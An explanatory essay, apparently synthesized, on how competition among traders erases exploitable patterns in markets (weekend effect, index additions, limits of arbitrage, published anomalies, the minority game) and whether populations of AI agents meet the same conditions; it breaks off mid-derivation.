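# When competition erases predictability, and whether populations of AI agents meet the conditions

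## What it means for competition to erase predictability

In financial markets, a price pattern that traders can forecast at a profit tends to disappear, because the traders who find it act on it and their trades move the price. This idea is part of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the information traders have, so nobody beats the market for long without taking on extra risk. Economists developed the idea for stocks and bonds, but the mechanism is not specific to finance. It needs parties who gain by forecasting one another and who can change what they do. Populations of AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf) may or may not meet these conditions, and how predictable they are depends partly on whether they do.

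### A stock that rises every Friday

Suppose a stock closes at $100 every Thursday, rises to $102 by Friday's close and falls back to $100 early the next week. After ten such weeks, a trader notices the pattern. She buys at $100 on Thursday afternoon and sells at $102 on Friday, making $2 a share minus 10 cents in trading costs. Her orders are small and nobody else has noticed the pattern, so the price rises to $102 again the following Friday.

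Then she trades larger amounts, and others who study the same price history join her. Their buying lifts Thursday's price, say to $100.80, and their selling holds Friday's down to $101.50, so the gain shrinks from $2 to 70 cents. To earn more than that, some traders buy on Wednesday, before the crowd, which moves part of the rise to Wednesday. Others sell borrowed shares on Friday and buy them back on Monday, which flattens the fall at the start of the week. The process stops once no two days' prices differ by more than the 10 cents it costs to trade. The stock now stays near $101 all week, and a latecomer who reads about the Friday rise and buys on Thursday will, on average, lose money. Economists would call this negative feedback, because acting on the forecast weakens the pattern behind it.

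The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009), called this behaviour anti-inductive. Induction means expecting the future to resemble the past, and it works for falling apples. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that lands heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imagined head and one imagined tail to the record, puts the chance of another head at 10/11. If heads stood for an above-market return on a stock, the chance would be close to one half, because everyone else would have seen the same nine results and traded on them.

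Yudkowsky meant the coin as an exaggeration, and it fails if taken literally because trading can't change a coin's bias. Traders instead set the price of a contract that pays $1 on heads, and they will bid it up to about 91 cents, where no profit is left. As a reader pointed out in the comments under Yudkowsky's post, only the next change in the contract's price becomes impossible to forecast, while the coin stays as easy to forecast as before.

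Real stock markets once had a weekday pattern, which Yudkowsky mentions with the days swapped. Early studies, which Philpot and Peterson (2011) reviewed in *A brief history and recent developments in day‐of‐the‐week effect literature*, found gains on Fridays and losses on Mondays. Robins and Smith (2016), in *No More Weekend Effect*, put the average weekend return on US stocks, counting each company equally, at minus 0.18 percent before 1975 and at a statistically insignificant minus 0.05 percent afterwards. Olson, Mossman and Chou (2015), in *The evolution of the weekend effect in US markets*, place the formal discovery in 1973 and find an immediate decline, which suggests that traders who had read the research may have caused it. They also find later periods in which the effect came back or even reversed, so the real history is less simple than the invented Friday stock, and timing alone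 cannot show what caused the decline.

### Predictable to whom

The economists Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argued that stable forecasting patterns "self-destruct" when many investors discover them. A fair test of efficiency therefore has to ask what a trader could have known and done at the time. Kahra, Schadewitz and Blevins (2005), in *Chasing Trends down Wall Street*, set out the definition that Timmermann and Granger built on this. A market is efficient at a given date if

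E[ f(R*, m, c) | Ω ] = 0

Here Ω is the information to hand, m is a forecasting model from the set that traders have at that date, R* is the next period's return after an adjustment for risk, c is the cost of trading, and f stands for the trades that someone using the model could make. In words, none of the models in use earns anything on average once its user has paid for risk and for trading. Anyone who wants to test the claim has to specify five things:

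- the forecasting models that exist at the time, including the ways of estimating them;
- the search technology for picking the best model or combination of models;
- the information traders can get in real time, ideally with what it costs them;
- a theory of how much extra return investors demand for bearing risk;
- trading costs, trading technology and any limits on holding the asset.

The first item covers only methods that have already been invented, so a market can be efficient today and still pay whoever invents a better method tomorrow. New techniques may have what Kahra and colleagues call a "honeymoon" before others catch up. Efficiency in this sense holds only "locally in time", and a model succeeds at first, then declines, and eventually becomes useless.

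Kahra and colleagues tested this with a trend-following rule on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The rule beat holding the index from the early 1960s until about 1980, then stopped working. They suggest that other traders may have learned the pattern, or that the market may have changed in ways the model could not capture. The data fit both explanations. This is a common difficulty with such evidence, because a pattern erased by competition looks much like one that disappeared for another reason.

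Under this definition, whether something is predictable depends on the Predictor, the party doing the forecasting, and on its information and methods. The economist Albert Kyle's standard model of trading, retold in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026), gives an example. An insider knows what an asset will finally be worth, v, and places an order x. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, and their orders add up to u. The dealer sees only the total, y = x + u, and sets the price at the best estimate of v given that total, p = E[v | y]. The insider can therefore forecast the next price move, while the dealer cannot. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) generalises the point to machine learning: a market may be efficient relative to simple strategies that look only at past prices and still contain structure that a learner with more computing power, longer memory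 or other data could find.

### Forecastable but not exploitable

Competition removes only exploitable patterns, which are those that leave a profit after all costs. When the Friday stock settled down, a small rise may have remained, perhaps a nickel. A patient statistician could forecast it, but no trader could profit from it because each attempt costs a dime.

Noguer i Alonso writes the condition as a subtraction. Take the expected gain from a strategy above the risk-free interest rate. Subtract the explicit costs of trading, then the amount by which the trader's own orders push the price the wrong way, then the cost of tying up capital and staying within risk limits. Competition drives the remainder to zero or below for the marginal trader, the one who is only just willing to bother. Nothing in the subtraction forces the first term to zero. (Nor could every trader's gain vanish, since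 gathering information is costly and someone has to earn enough to pay for it.)

Even the first term concerns only averages. In a simple model of daily returns, r = σε, where σ is the day's volatility, known in advance, and ε is a random shock with an average of zero. The direction of tomorrow's move is then impossible to forecast, but its likely size is easy to forecast. Real markets behave roughly like this, since calm days tend to follow each other, as do volatile ones. Noguer i Alonso concludes that "random" is the wrong word for prices, because they have causes at every level and competition has neutralised only one narrow feature of them.

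Predictability and exploitability do not imply each other. A predictable profit of a nickel is too small to be worth pursuing. A contract that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads is mispriced at 40 cents, and worth buying even for someone who has no idea how the coin will land.

### The fund and the price

A second distinction, between outcome predictability and agent predictability, matters more for AI agents. Outcome predictability is how well a Predictor can forecast the joint result of many participants' choices, such as a price, while agent predictability is how well it can forecast what one participant will do. The two need not rise and fall together.

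Index funds' trades have stayed predictable even as the price gains that accompany them have shrunk. These funds promise to hold the stocks in an index, so when the S&P 500 committee announces that it will add a company, funds that track the index have to buy its shares. Everyone knows which shares they will buy and roughly when. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) found that in the 1990s, a stock joining the index gained an average of 7.4 percent relative to the market. Over the most recent decade of its data, the average gain was less than 1 percent.

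Over the same years, the funds grew larger and their trades became, if anything, easier to predict. In the working-paper version, Greenwood and Sammon (2022) estimate that tracking funds bought almost none of a newly added company's shares in the early 1990s and more than 6 percent of them by the end of the period. The change came an average of 4.8 days after the announcement, which gave traders ample warning. Trading also became more concentrated on the day of the change, which accounted for 15 percent of the volume in the surrounding two months in the 1990s and almost 30 percent in the 2010s.

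It is less clear why the price gain vanished. Greenwood and Sammon find mixed evidence that speculators now buy ahead of the announcement, and it is still hard to predict which company the committee will pick. Part of the reason is that more than 80 percent of additions now move up from an index of mid-sized companies, so the funds that track that index have to sell just as the S&P 500 funds buy. Other professional investors have also learned to stand ready with shares to sell. Whatever the mix of causes, anyone can predict the S&P 500 funds' orders, but trading on that knowledge earns almost nothing. Because the buying is so easy to foresee, other investors can prepare for it, and their preparation keeps the price steady.

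Noguer i Alonso notes the same split at the scale of seconds. Buy orders tend to follow buy orders, so order flow is predictable, but price changes are nearly unpredictable because dealers adjust their quotes and trading costs absorb the remaining predictability.

### Newcomb's problem and the argument from markets

In decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, the question comes up in a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A Predictor has already forecast the choice. If it forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1 million inside; otherwise it left the box empty. Whatever is already in the boxes, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque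 one. Yet agents who take only the opaque box tend to leave with $1 million.

The puzzle arises even if the Predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. If it is right with probability p, people who take one box average p × $1,000,000, and people who take both average $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The first figure is larger whenever p exceeds 0.5005.

Thousands of well-funded people try to forecast what other traders will do, and hardly any succeed for long. This looks like evidence that no such Predictor could exist for any agent worth worrying about. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* also uses efficient markets as its main analogy for a highly capable agent. It defines an agent as "efficient" relative to an observer if the observer can never systematically foresee the agent's errors. But a Newcomb Predictor can forecast an agent's choices without foreseeing any errors.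 For example, anyone who knows tic-tac-toe can forecast many of a perfect player's moves, even though the player makes no mistakes.

The agents in question today are mostly language-model agents. Each uses a large language model, a neural network that continues text, to decide what to do, and acts through tools such as a web browser or a trading account. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

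pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The number T is the sampling temperature. Suppose the decision is between "buy" and "sell", and the score for "buy" is higher by 2. At a temperature of 1, the software draws "buy" 88 percent of the time. That falls to 73 percent at a temperature of 2 and rises to 98 percent at 0.5. Near zero, the software draws "buy" practically every time. Raising the temperature makes the draw more random but doesn't change which answer is more likely. Even at a temperature of 2, a Predictor who always guesses "buy" is right far more often than Newcomb's problem requires.

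Set out in full, the argument from markets runs as follows:

1. Competition removes exploitable patterns wherever four conditions hold: a payoff to prediction, cheap action on forecasts, many independent competitors, and opposed interests.
2. Populations of AI agents meet the four conditions.
3. If nobody can forecast the joint outcome of a group's choices, nobody can forecast the agents who produce it.

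Therefore, nobody can forecast AI agents.

The Friday stock met all four conditions. First, a correct forecast earns the forecaster something. Second, the gain from using a forecast exceeds the resources needed to use it. Third, enough parties search independently that none of them can keep a pattern to itself. Economists and physicists study this situation in the minority game, where whoever picks the less crowded side wins. Fourth, one party's gain is another's loss, as in the game of matching pennies, so the loser has a reason to change its habits.

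If the first premise holds, it also applies outside finance. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post extended it to every contest between learners, citing bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics, but added that what matters is how fast each side learns relative to the other. The second premise is a factual claim about how people build and deploy AI agents, and it could be true in some settings and false in others.

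Index funds are a direct counterexample to the third premise as a general rule. There is also a gap between the second and third premises. The first two establish only that no exploitable patterns remain, while the third assumes that nobody can forecast the outcome. The leftover nickel on Fridays can be forecast but not exploited. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Traders who fail to outguess one another have roughly similar information and need to profit from their forecasts. Newcomb's Predictor has no trading costs or rivals, and if the agent is a language model, the Predictor might have a copy of it.

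## Paying for predictions and acting on them cheaply

A payoff to prediction and cheap action on forecasts both concern the party doing the forecasting. Suppose a forecast is right with probability p, and acting on it earns g when it is right and loses l when it is wrong. There is a payoff to prediction if the average result is positive and the forecaster gets to keep it:

p × g − (1 − p) × l > 0

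Action is cheap if the same average exceeds C, the full cost of finding the forecast and using it:

p × g − (1 − p) × l > C

C includes research, fees, interest on borrowed money and the cost of having to wait.

Any forecast that passes the second test also passes the first, but forecasts fail the two tests for different reasons. A forecast of when a stranger will water his lawn fails the first because nobody would pay for it. A company's accountant could make a lot of money from next week's earnings figures, but they fail the second test because the law forbids her to trade on them. The forecast about the Friday stock passed both tests while the gain was 70 cents and the cost was 10 cents, so traders kept coming. In some versions of the minority game, a player similarly sits out when the expected gain is below a threshold.

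The forecaster also has to be able to reinvest the gain. A trader who starts with $10,000 and earns 1 percent a week has about $16,800 after a year, so her later trades move prices more. Someone who wins a certificate in a forecasting contest may be just as accurate but has no money from the win to trade with.

### Why some predictability has to remain

Because research costs money, competition has to leave some gain from forecasting. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) presents a model that shows how much.

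Traders in the model choose between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset's return is u = θ + ε. Anyone can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who pay buy more when θ is high, which raises the price, so those who don't pay can infer something about θ from the price. They can't infer it exactly because the supply of the asset also fluctuates for unrelated reasons. A high price may mean that informed traders are buying, or only that few shares are for sale.

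As more traders pay for θ, the price reveals more of it, and paying for it becomes less worthwhile. The market settles when traders do equally well whether they pay or not. If some traders pay and others don't, this happens where

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and θ. It equals 1 if the price reveals θ completely and 0 if it reveals nothing about θ. The number a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ, the part of the return that traders can learn, divided by the variance of ε, the part they can't.

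For example, suppose a is 0.0001 per dollar, which means a trader would pay about $50 to avoid a coin toss for $1,000. If information costs $1,000, then ac = 0.1, and with n = 1 the right-hand side is e^0.2 − 1, or 0.22, so the price captures 78 percent of the variation in θ. It captures 98 percent if information costs $100, and 18 percent if it costs $3,000. Above about $3,470, nobody buys the information, and the price contains no information about θ.

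The remaining 22 percent in the first case pays for the research. A trader who has bought the information forecasts the return with 18 percent less error variance than one who has seen only the price. The ratio of the two variances, e^(−2ac), depends only on risk aversion (a) and the cost of the information (c). A Predictor can therefore still forecast the return better than the price alone allows, but only by paying for information the price doesn't reveal.

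In the model, bigger swings in supply don't make the price less informative, as long as enough traders are left to become informed. If the swings double in size, the price becomes harder to read, so being informed becomes more profitable. Twice as many traders then pay for information, and their trading restores ρ² to exactly its old value.

The model has no stable outcome if supply doesn't fluctuate at all. As soon as anyone pays for θ, everyone can infer it from the price, so each buyer of information would do better to stop paying. But if they all stop, nobody can infer θ from the price, and somebody gains by paying again, provided information isn't too expensive. Grossman and Stiglitz proved their results only for one convenient set of assumptions about risk and probability, but this argument doesn't depend on those details.

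They also found that when information is very cheap, nearly everyone buys it. Prices are then highly informative, but hardly anyone trades, because people who know the same things have little reason to trade with each other.

### Correct forecasts that run out of money

In that model, traders pay only for research. Real trades also tie up capital and may lose money for months before they make a profit. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines how this affects arbitrage, which means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling the same asset where it is expensive.

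Their first example is one of the safest kinds of arbitrage. A contract to deliver German government bonds trades at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London and sells in Frankfurt, and has to deposit a total of 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If both prices move to 242,500, she collects 2,500 marks from each exchange and gets her deposit back. But if the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 first, the exchange there demands another 5,000 marks. Her forecast is still correct, since the two prices must meet by the delivery date, but if she can't find the money, she has to close the trade at a loss.

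Professional arbitrageurs mostly use other people's money, which makes this worse. Their clients don't understand the trades in detail, so they judge a fund by its recent results. In Shleifer and Vishny's main example, scaled up to round numbers, an asset is certain to be worth $100 in the end. Pessimistic traders alone would price it at $70. Arbitrage funds have $20 to spend, and their buying lifts the price to $90. Then the pessimism deepens, and the price without the funds would be $60. For every dollar the funds have lost, their clients withdraw another 20 cents. This leaves the funds with $16.36, and the price falls to $76.36.

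Anyone who bought at that price would earn 31 percent when the asset recovered, compared with 11 percent at $90. But the funds are selling, because they can no longer afford all the shares they held. If they could have replaced the lost money, the price would have fallen only to $80. The funds know this could happen, but in the example they still invest everything at the start if they think the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35 percent.

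Shleifer and Vishny attribute to Milton Friedman the argument that arbitrageurs could destabilise prices only if they lost money on average, and that such traders would not last. Shleifer and Vishny agree that arbitrageurs profit on average, but argue that losses come when prices are furthest from the asset's value, which is when more money would help most. Some funds reduce the problem by restricting withdrawals, but lenders can still demand repayment, and managers who fear withdrawals may sell early.

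Forecasters with little money can sometimes persuade others to act on a forecast, if they can prove it to people who already hold the asset. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes small traders who spent heavily on investigating companies they believed to be overvalued, bet against them and then published their findings. The prices fell, even for stocks that were very hard to bet against.

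### Mistakes in plain sight

To bet against an overpriced stock, a trader usually has to sell it short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and later buying shares to return to the lender. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) studied what happens when there are too few shares to borrow.

On March 2, 2000, the network-equipment company 3Com sold the public 5 percent of Palm, its handheld-computer subsidiary. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders within the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least as much as the Palm shares its owner would receive. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145. 3Com closed at $81.81. At those prices, the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities, was valued at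 minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total.

The error was easy to find, and newspapers explained it the next day. In theory, the trade was simple too. For each 3Com share bought, a trader would short about 1.5 Palm shares and keep $63 in cash. Within the year, 3Com would hand over the Palm shares needed to repay the loan, and the trader would still own a share in the rest of 3Com.

Palm shares were hard to borrow. Only a twentieth of them were on the market, many belonged to individuals whose shares are rarely lent, and institutions generally agreed not to lend theirs right after the sale. There was no central exchange for loans, so each borrower had to find a lender. But loans became available over time. In the first monthly count, short sellers had borrowed and sold 19 percent of the publicly traded shares, and by mid-July they had sold 148 percent. The figure can exceed 100 percent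 because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it again.

Options prices show how much the shortage mattered. Traders can use options to replicate the payoff of a short sale without borrowing shares. On March 17, a trader who shorted Palm this way until November in effect sold it at $39.12, while the stock itself traded at $55.25. The rest of 3Com was worth minus $16.26 a share that day based on Palm's stock price, but $1.56 based on the price implied by six-month options. Most of the apparent profit was therefore unavailable to anyone who had to pay the real cost of shorting Palm.

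The gap closed after 48 trading days, just after 3Com announced when it would distribute the shares. Lamont and Thaler looked at 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000 and found six in which the parent company's price was clearly too low in the same way. In all six, the gap narrowed and eventually disappeared, so its direction was easy to forecast. Lamont did make money from some mispriced options, though he and Thaler suspect that larger trades would have moved the options' prices and eliminated the profit.

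Palm was expensive to short, but some traders managed it. An individual house can't be shorted, and Yudkowsky uses this to show how prices can be wrong without offering a profit to those who know it. In his imaginary town, 10,000 houses are for sale. Twenty thousand buyers believe that prices can only rise, while 10,000 fund managers expect the local oil business to fail and house prices to crash as a result. The optimists bid against one another until half of them give up. The managers can decline to buy, but they can't borrow a house, sell it to an optimist and buy it back after the crash, so prices stay too high even though their fall is predictable.

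A current homeowner could profit by selling, but only once. If a house were obviously too cheap, though, any of the managers could buy it, and their bids would raise the price. So a town like this can have many overpriced houses and few underpriced ones, because the managers can easily act on a forecast that prices will rise but can't act on a forecast that they will fall.

### Ninety-seven published patterns

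Palm's price was an extreme case. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) tests more broadly whether traders remove patterns they can profit from. It covers 97 characteristics that academic studies had linked to later stock returns, such as a company's recent price gains or its sales relative to its share price. For each one, McLean and Pontiff calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest.

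The portfolios earned an average of 0.58 percent a month during the years that the original studies covered. Compared with those years, the average return was 26 percent lower between the end of the study period and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication.

The middle period, between the end of the original sample and publication, helps separate luck from trading on the research. A researcher who searches enough data will find some patterns by luck, and those should weaken as soon as the sample ends, whether or not anyone reads about them. Some traders may also have seen the research before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26 percent as the most that luck could explain. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to trading by people who had learned of the pattern. Consistent with this, trading volume in the relevant stocks rose after publication, as did short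 selling of the stocks predicted to do poorly. A general decline over time doesn't explain the result, because returns were still 53 percent lower after they removed whatever affected all the portfolios in a given month.

More of the return remained in portfolios where acting on the forecast was costly. These portfolios held more small stocks, stocks with a wide gap between buying and selling prices, and stocks with large company-specific price swings, which traders can't offset by betting against the rest of the market. This fits the second condition, that acting on forecasts is cheap.

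Later studies have found declines of a similar size. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) examined 72 patterns and found that returns relative to risk fell by about half after publication, with larger drops for recent discoveries. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) found that average returns were about 25 percent lower three years after the original sample ended, 40 percent lower after five years and 50 percent lower after ten. The effect of luck in the original data would disappear within months, so this slow decline suggests that luck was not the only cause.

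Some returns might have been fair payment for bearing risk, and those should survive publication, since reading about a risk doesn't remove it. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) compared patterns that the original studies attributed to risk with those they attributed to mispricing. Returns fell by 42 percent overall after the original samples ended, and returns on the patterns attributed to risk fell at least as much as the others. Either many of the risk explanations were wrong, or the payment for bearing risk shrank.

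Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, updated the American evidence with about 200 patterns. They split the data at the end of 2005, by which time quoting prices in cents and computerised trading had made acting on a forecast much cheaper. They also looked separately at roughly the 3,000 largest companies, whose shares are the easiest to trade. The table gives the median monthly return before trading costs.

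| Period | All stocks | Larger companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

On $1 million of stock bought and another $1 million sold short, 0.07 percent is $700 a month. The true return may be even lower, because the results for individual patterns among the larger companies varied about as much as they would if every true return were zero. The average in the first column is higher, at 0.19 percent, but earlier work that Chen and Welch cite puts the average return across all stocks in the same period at about minus 0.01 percent after trading costs. This is a real example of the leftover nickel on Fridays.

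The comparison can't separate the effect of publication from the effect of cheaper trading, since both happened over the same years. It also covers only published methods used in the standard way. New methods may still be profitable, and the AI agent in *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), for example, earned unusually high daily returns on stocks.

Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested 241 patterns in 39 countries using data from 1980 to 2015. In the United States, returns from these patterns fell by 62 percent after publication, or 66 percent when larger companies counted for more. They found no reliable decline in any of the other 38 countries. Investors in Frankfurt or Tokyo could read the same journals, so publication alone was evidently not enough to reduce returns.

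Jacobs and Müller conclude that barriers to investing across borders keep arbitrageurs out. They infer this from the returns and did not measure the barriers directly, but another result supports them. In the largest foreign markets, a decline did sometimes appear when they kept only big companies or patterns that had been about as profitable there as in the United States. In most of these comparisons, the drop was still smaller than the American one, so the cost of trading individual stocks can't be the whole explanation.

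The foreign results also bear on how much of the American decline was luck. In the major foreign markets, returns after the original samples ended were still about two-thirds as large as the original American returns. Patterns found by luck in American data would not have worked there. But Jacobs and Müller cite a study by Linnainmaa and Roberts of 36 patterns based on company accounts. Returns on these patterns were about 60 percent lower both before and after the original sample periods than during them. Traders reading the research can't explain the lower returns in the earlier years, so for accounting patterns luck may explain far more than McLean and Pontiff's 26 percent. There is good evidence that traders erase profitable patterns, but how much of the decline they cause is still disputed.

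### What a copy of an agent is worth

Forecasting a company's profits takes research, but forecasting a language-model agent may take only a second copy of it. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and others charge for access by the token. A Predictor can therefore often run the same model the agent's owner uses for cents or a few dollars, without needing a theory of how it works.

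An agent's choices depend on its owner's instructions, its tools and what it has read so far, as well as on its model. A Predictor that has the model must still guess whichever of these it can't see. Even a perfect copy of the agent may choose differently, because the software picks tokens with some randomness. If the Predictor runs one copy of the agent that chooses "buy" 88 percent of the time, and assumes the agent will make the same choice as the copy, it is right 79 percent of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). If it runs many copies and bets on the most common answer, it is right 88 percent of the time, and running more copies won't improve on that.

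So C can be very small, but a forecast earns something only if the Predictor can use it to win a bet, set a price or reach something scarce first. Knowing which words an agent will use to summarise tomorrow's weather report, for example, is worth nothing to anyone.

Suppose a hotel sends an agent to buy 100 chairs that normally cost $200 each. A seller tests different quotes on 50 copies of the agent, at 20 cents a run, and finds that they nearly always accept anything up to $240. She quotes $235. If the real agent accepts, she makes an extra $3,500 after spending $10 on computing. But if the hotel has privately told its agent to pay no more than $210, her copies lack that instruction, so her forecast is wrong and she may lose the sale. The forecast is cheap, but the most valuable information, the hotel's limit, may still be hard to get.

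The Predictor will often be an AI agent itself, and its owner's rules may stop it from acting on its forecasts. One laboratory's agent might foresee that another's will book the last free hour on a shared microscope at nine o'clock. The forecast is useless if a supervisor who arrives at ten must approve the first agent's bookings. An agent that can forecast a market's prices but is not allowed to trade cannot use its forecasts either. Limits on how often an agent may place orders or how much it may spend have a milder effect. With $500 to invest, an agent that foresees a 1 percent price rise can make at most $5. An owner who cuts the budget after a few losses would recreate Shleifer and Vishny's problem, because the agent would have the least to spend when its forecasts might be worth the most.

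Human approval can also protect the agent being forecast. If a manager at the hotel has to approve the chair purchase, the seller needs to forecast the manager's decision as well, and she has no copy of him.

Cheap copies of an agent also have the effect that Grossman and Stiglitz found for cheap information. If anyone can run the agent for 20 cents, everyone who might bet on its choice has the same forecast, so nobody will take the other side of the bet. The agent itself stays as easy to forecast as before, like Yudkowsky's coin. The hotel has a reason to change its agent's habits because it paid $3,500 too much for chairs, but an agent whose choices matter only to people who bet on them can stay as predictable as it was.

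## How many competitors it takes

The Friday pattern survived one trader with small orders and disappeared once others joined her. It is hard to say how many others that takes in a real market, because nobody can count the people looking for a pattern. Physicists have worked out the number for a simplified market called the minority game, which grew out of a puzzle about a bar.

### The bar on Thursday nights

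El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, used to have Irish music on Thursdays. The economist Brian Arthur recalls in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that people went if they expected few others and stayed home if they expected a crowd. He modeled their choice in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994).

In the model, 100 people decide separately each week whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if the crowd fits into 60 seats. They know only past attendance. Each person has a few rules of thumb for forecasting the next crowd, such as the average of recent weeks, and follows whichever rule has worked best so far. A rule works if it leads to the right decision, even when its forecast is far off. If 59 people turn up, a forecast of 5 is more useful than a forecast of 61, because it leads the person to go.

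No rule can work for everyone, since if everybody believed a forecast of 40, all 100 would come. Rules also lose their value as they become popular. *The Bar Problem* (Futility Closet, 2022) quotes an example from Arthur in which 70 percent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people for a while. Only about 30 people then turn up, which discredits those rules and favours the ones that forecast about 30. Arthur found that people's beliefs keep changing, but attendance still averages about 60.

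Challet, Marsili and Ottino (2003) point out in *Shedding light on El Farol* that it takes no intelligence to produce an average attendance of about 60. If people pick their rules at random from all possible ones, a rule's forecast is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. It falls below 60 about 60 percent of the time, so about 60 people go each week even if nobody learns anything. It is harder to say how far attendance strays from 60 in a given week, and whether anyone can predict the direction.

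### Measuring what is left to predict

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang adapted the bar problem into the minority game in 1997. In each round, N agents choose at the same time whether to buy or sell. Each purchase counts as +1 and each sale as −1, and A is the total. An agent that chose a receives −a × A. If 60 agents buy and 40 sell, A is 20, so each seller gains 20 and each buyer loses 20. Together the agents lose 400, and they would lose less if they split more evenly.

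Before choosing, all agents see which of P states the world is in. The state might be a piece of news or the record of which side won recent rounds. For a record of the last six rounds, P = 2⁶ = 64. A strategy is a table that lists "buy" or "sell" for every state. In the standard game, each agent starts with two tables filled in by coin tosses, keeps a running score of how well each would have done, and uses the one with the higher score.

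The usual measure of predictability is

H = (1/P) Σ ⟨A|μ⟩²

where μ is a state, ⟨A|μ⟩ is the average imbalance over all the rounds in which that state came up, and the sum runs over all P states. Suppose there are only two states. In one, buyers outnumber sellers by 4 on average, and in the other, sellers outnumber buyers by 4. The overall average is zero, as uninformative as the bar's average of 60. But H is (16 + 16)/2 = 16, and anyone who sees the state knows which side is likelier to win. H is zero only if the average imbalance is zero in every state. It therefore measures outcome predictability for a Predictor who sees the current state and nothing else.

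### Three agents per state

H falls as agents join, because the newcomers exploit any imbalance they find and so reduce it. In simulations, Challet and Marsili found that H reaches zero at a definite point, when P/N falls to about 0.34 (*Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, 1999). Later calculations put the critical ratio at 0.3374, or just under three agents per state. With 64 states, that is about 190 agents.

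The threshold is sharp because of how the agents learn. Some agents have one table that stays ahead even while they are using it, so they never switch. Physicists call these agents frozen. The others keep switching between their tables, and only they can still adjust to an imbalance. Removing the imbalance in 64 states takes 64 separate adjustments. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* (2006) derives a condition consistent with this, in which the threshold comes where the number of agents who still switch equals the number of states. At the threshold, about 126 of the 190 agents are frozen and 64 are not.

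If still more agents join, neither of an agent's two tables has a lasting advantage, and all the agents keep switching. H stays at zero, so the outcome is no easier to forecast from the state, but the agents start to crowd onto the same side. The imbalance in a typical round can then be larger than if everyone had tossed a coin, which leaves the agents worse off.

"Many competitors" in this model therefore means many relative to the number of situations they have to tell apart. Five yes-or-no signals make 32 states and require about 95 agents, so a hundred agents are just enough. A sixth signal doubles the number needed. Agents with more tables can make up for some of a shortfall in numbers, since each extra table gives an agent another way to adjust.

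### Producers and speculators

In the standard game, everyone speculates and has to play every round. *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model* (Challet and Marsili, 2002) solves a version that looks more like a market, with two kinds of trader. Producers use the market because their business requires it, as an importer does when she buys foreign currency. They trade every round and always respond to a given state the same way. Speculators trade only to profit from price changes. Each has a single random table and sits out when following it hasn't been profitable.

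Suppose there are 64 states and 64 producers. Each producer's response to each state is chosen at random and then fixed, so the producers' purchases and sales in any given state typically differ by about 8 orders. Speculators can exploit this recurring imbalance. Without speculators, H is 64. The table shows how H falls as speculators arrive, based on the equations in *Effects of Tobin Taxes in Minority Game markets* (Bianconi, Galla and Marsili, 2006) and the assumption that speculators will trade for any gain, however small.

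| Speculators | H | Typical imbalance (square root of H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 8.0 |
| 64 | 39 | 6.2 |
| 128 | 19 | 4.4 |
| 192 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 266 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the threshold, about 4.15 speculators per state. When there are as many speculators as producers, they remove only about two-fifths of H. Even with three times as many speculators as producers, the typical imbalance is still more than 2 orders. The equations are exact only for an infinitely large market with the same proportions, so the results of a simulation with 64 states would scatter around these figures.

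The producers also benefit from this. They lose money on average because they often trade on the crowded side, and speculators who take the other side reduce those losses.

### The smallest gain worth trading for

Most speculators want more than a tiny gain. In the model, each trades only if her table earns more than a threshold ε per round on average. This threshold could represent a trading fee, the interest she could earn elsewhere, or her dislike of risk.

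Published accounts disagree about how ε affects predictability. In 2001, Challet, Marsili and Zhang simulated several positive values of ε and reported in *Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games* that H fell to zero once there were enough speculators. The number required did not depend on ε. On this account, a minimum gain changes how many speculators trade, but nothing stays predictable in the long run.

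The exact solution that Challet and Marsili published the following year implies something else. They showed that the speculators' learning drives down the quantity

H + 2ε × (average number of speculators trading)

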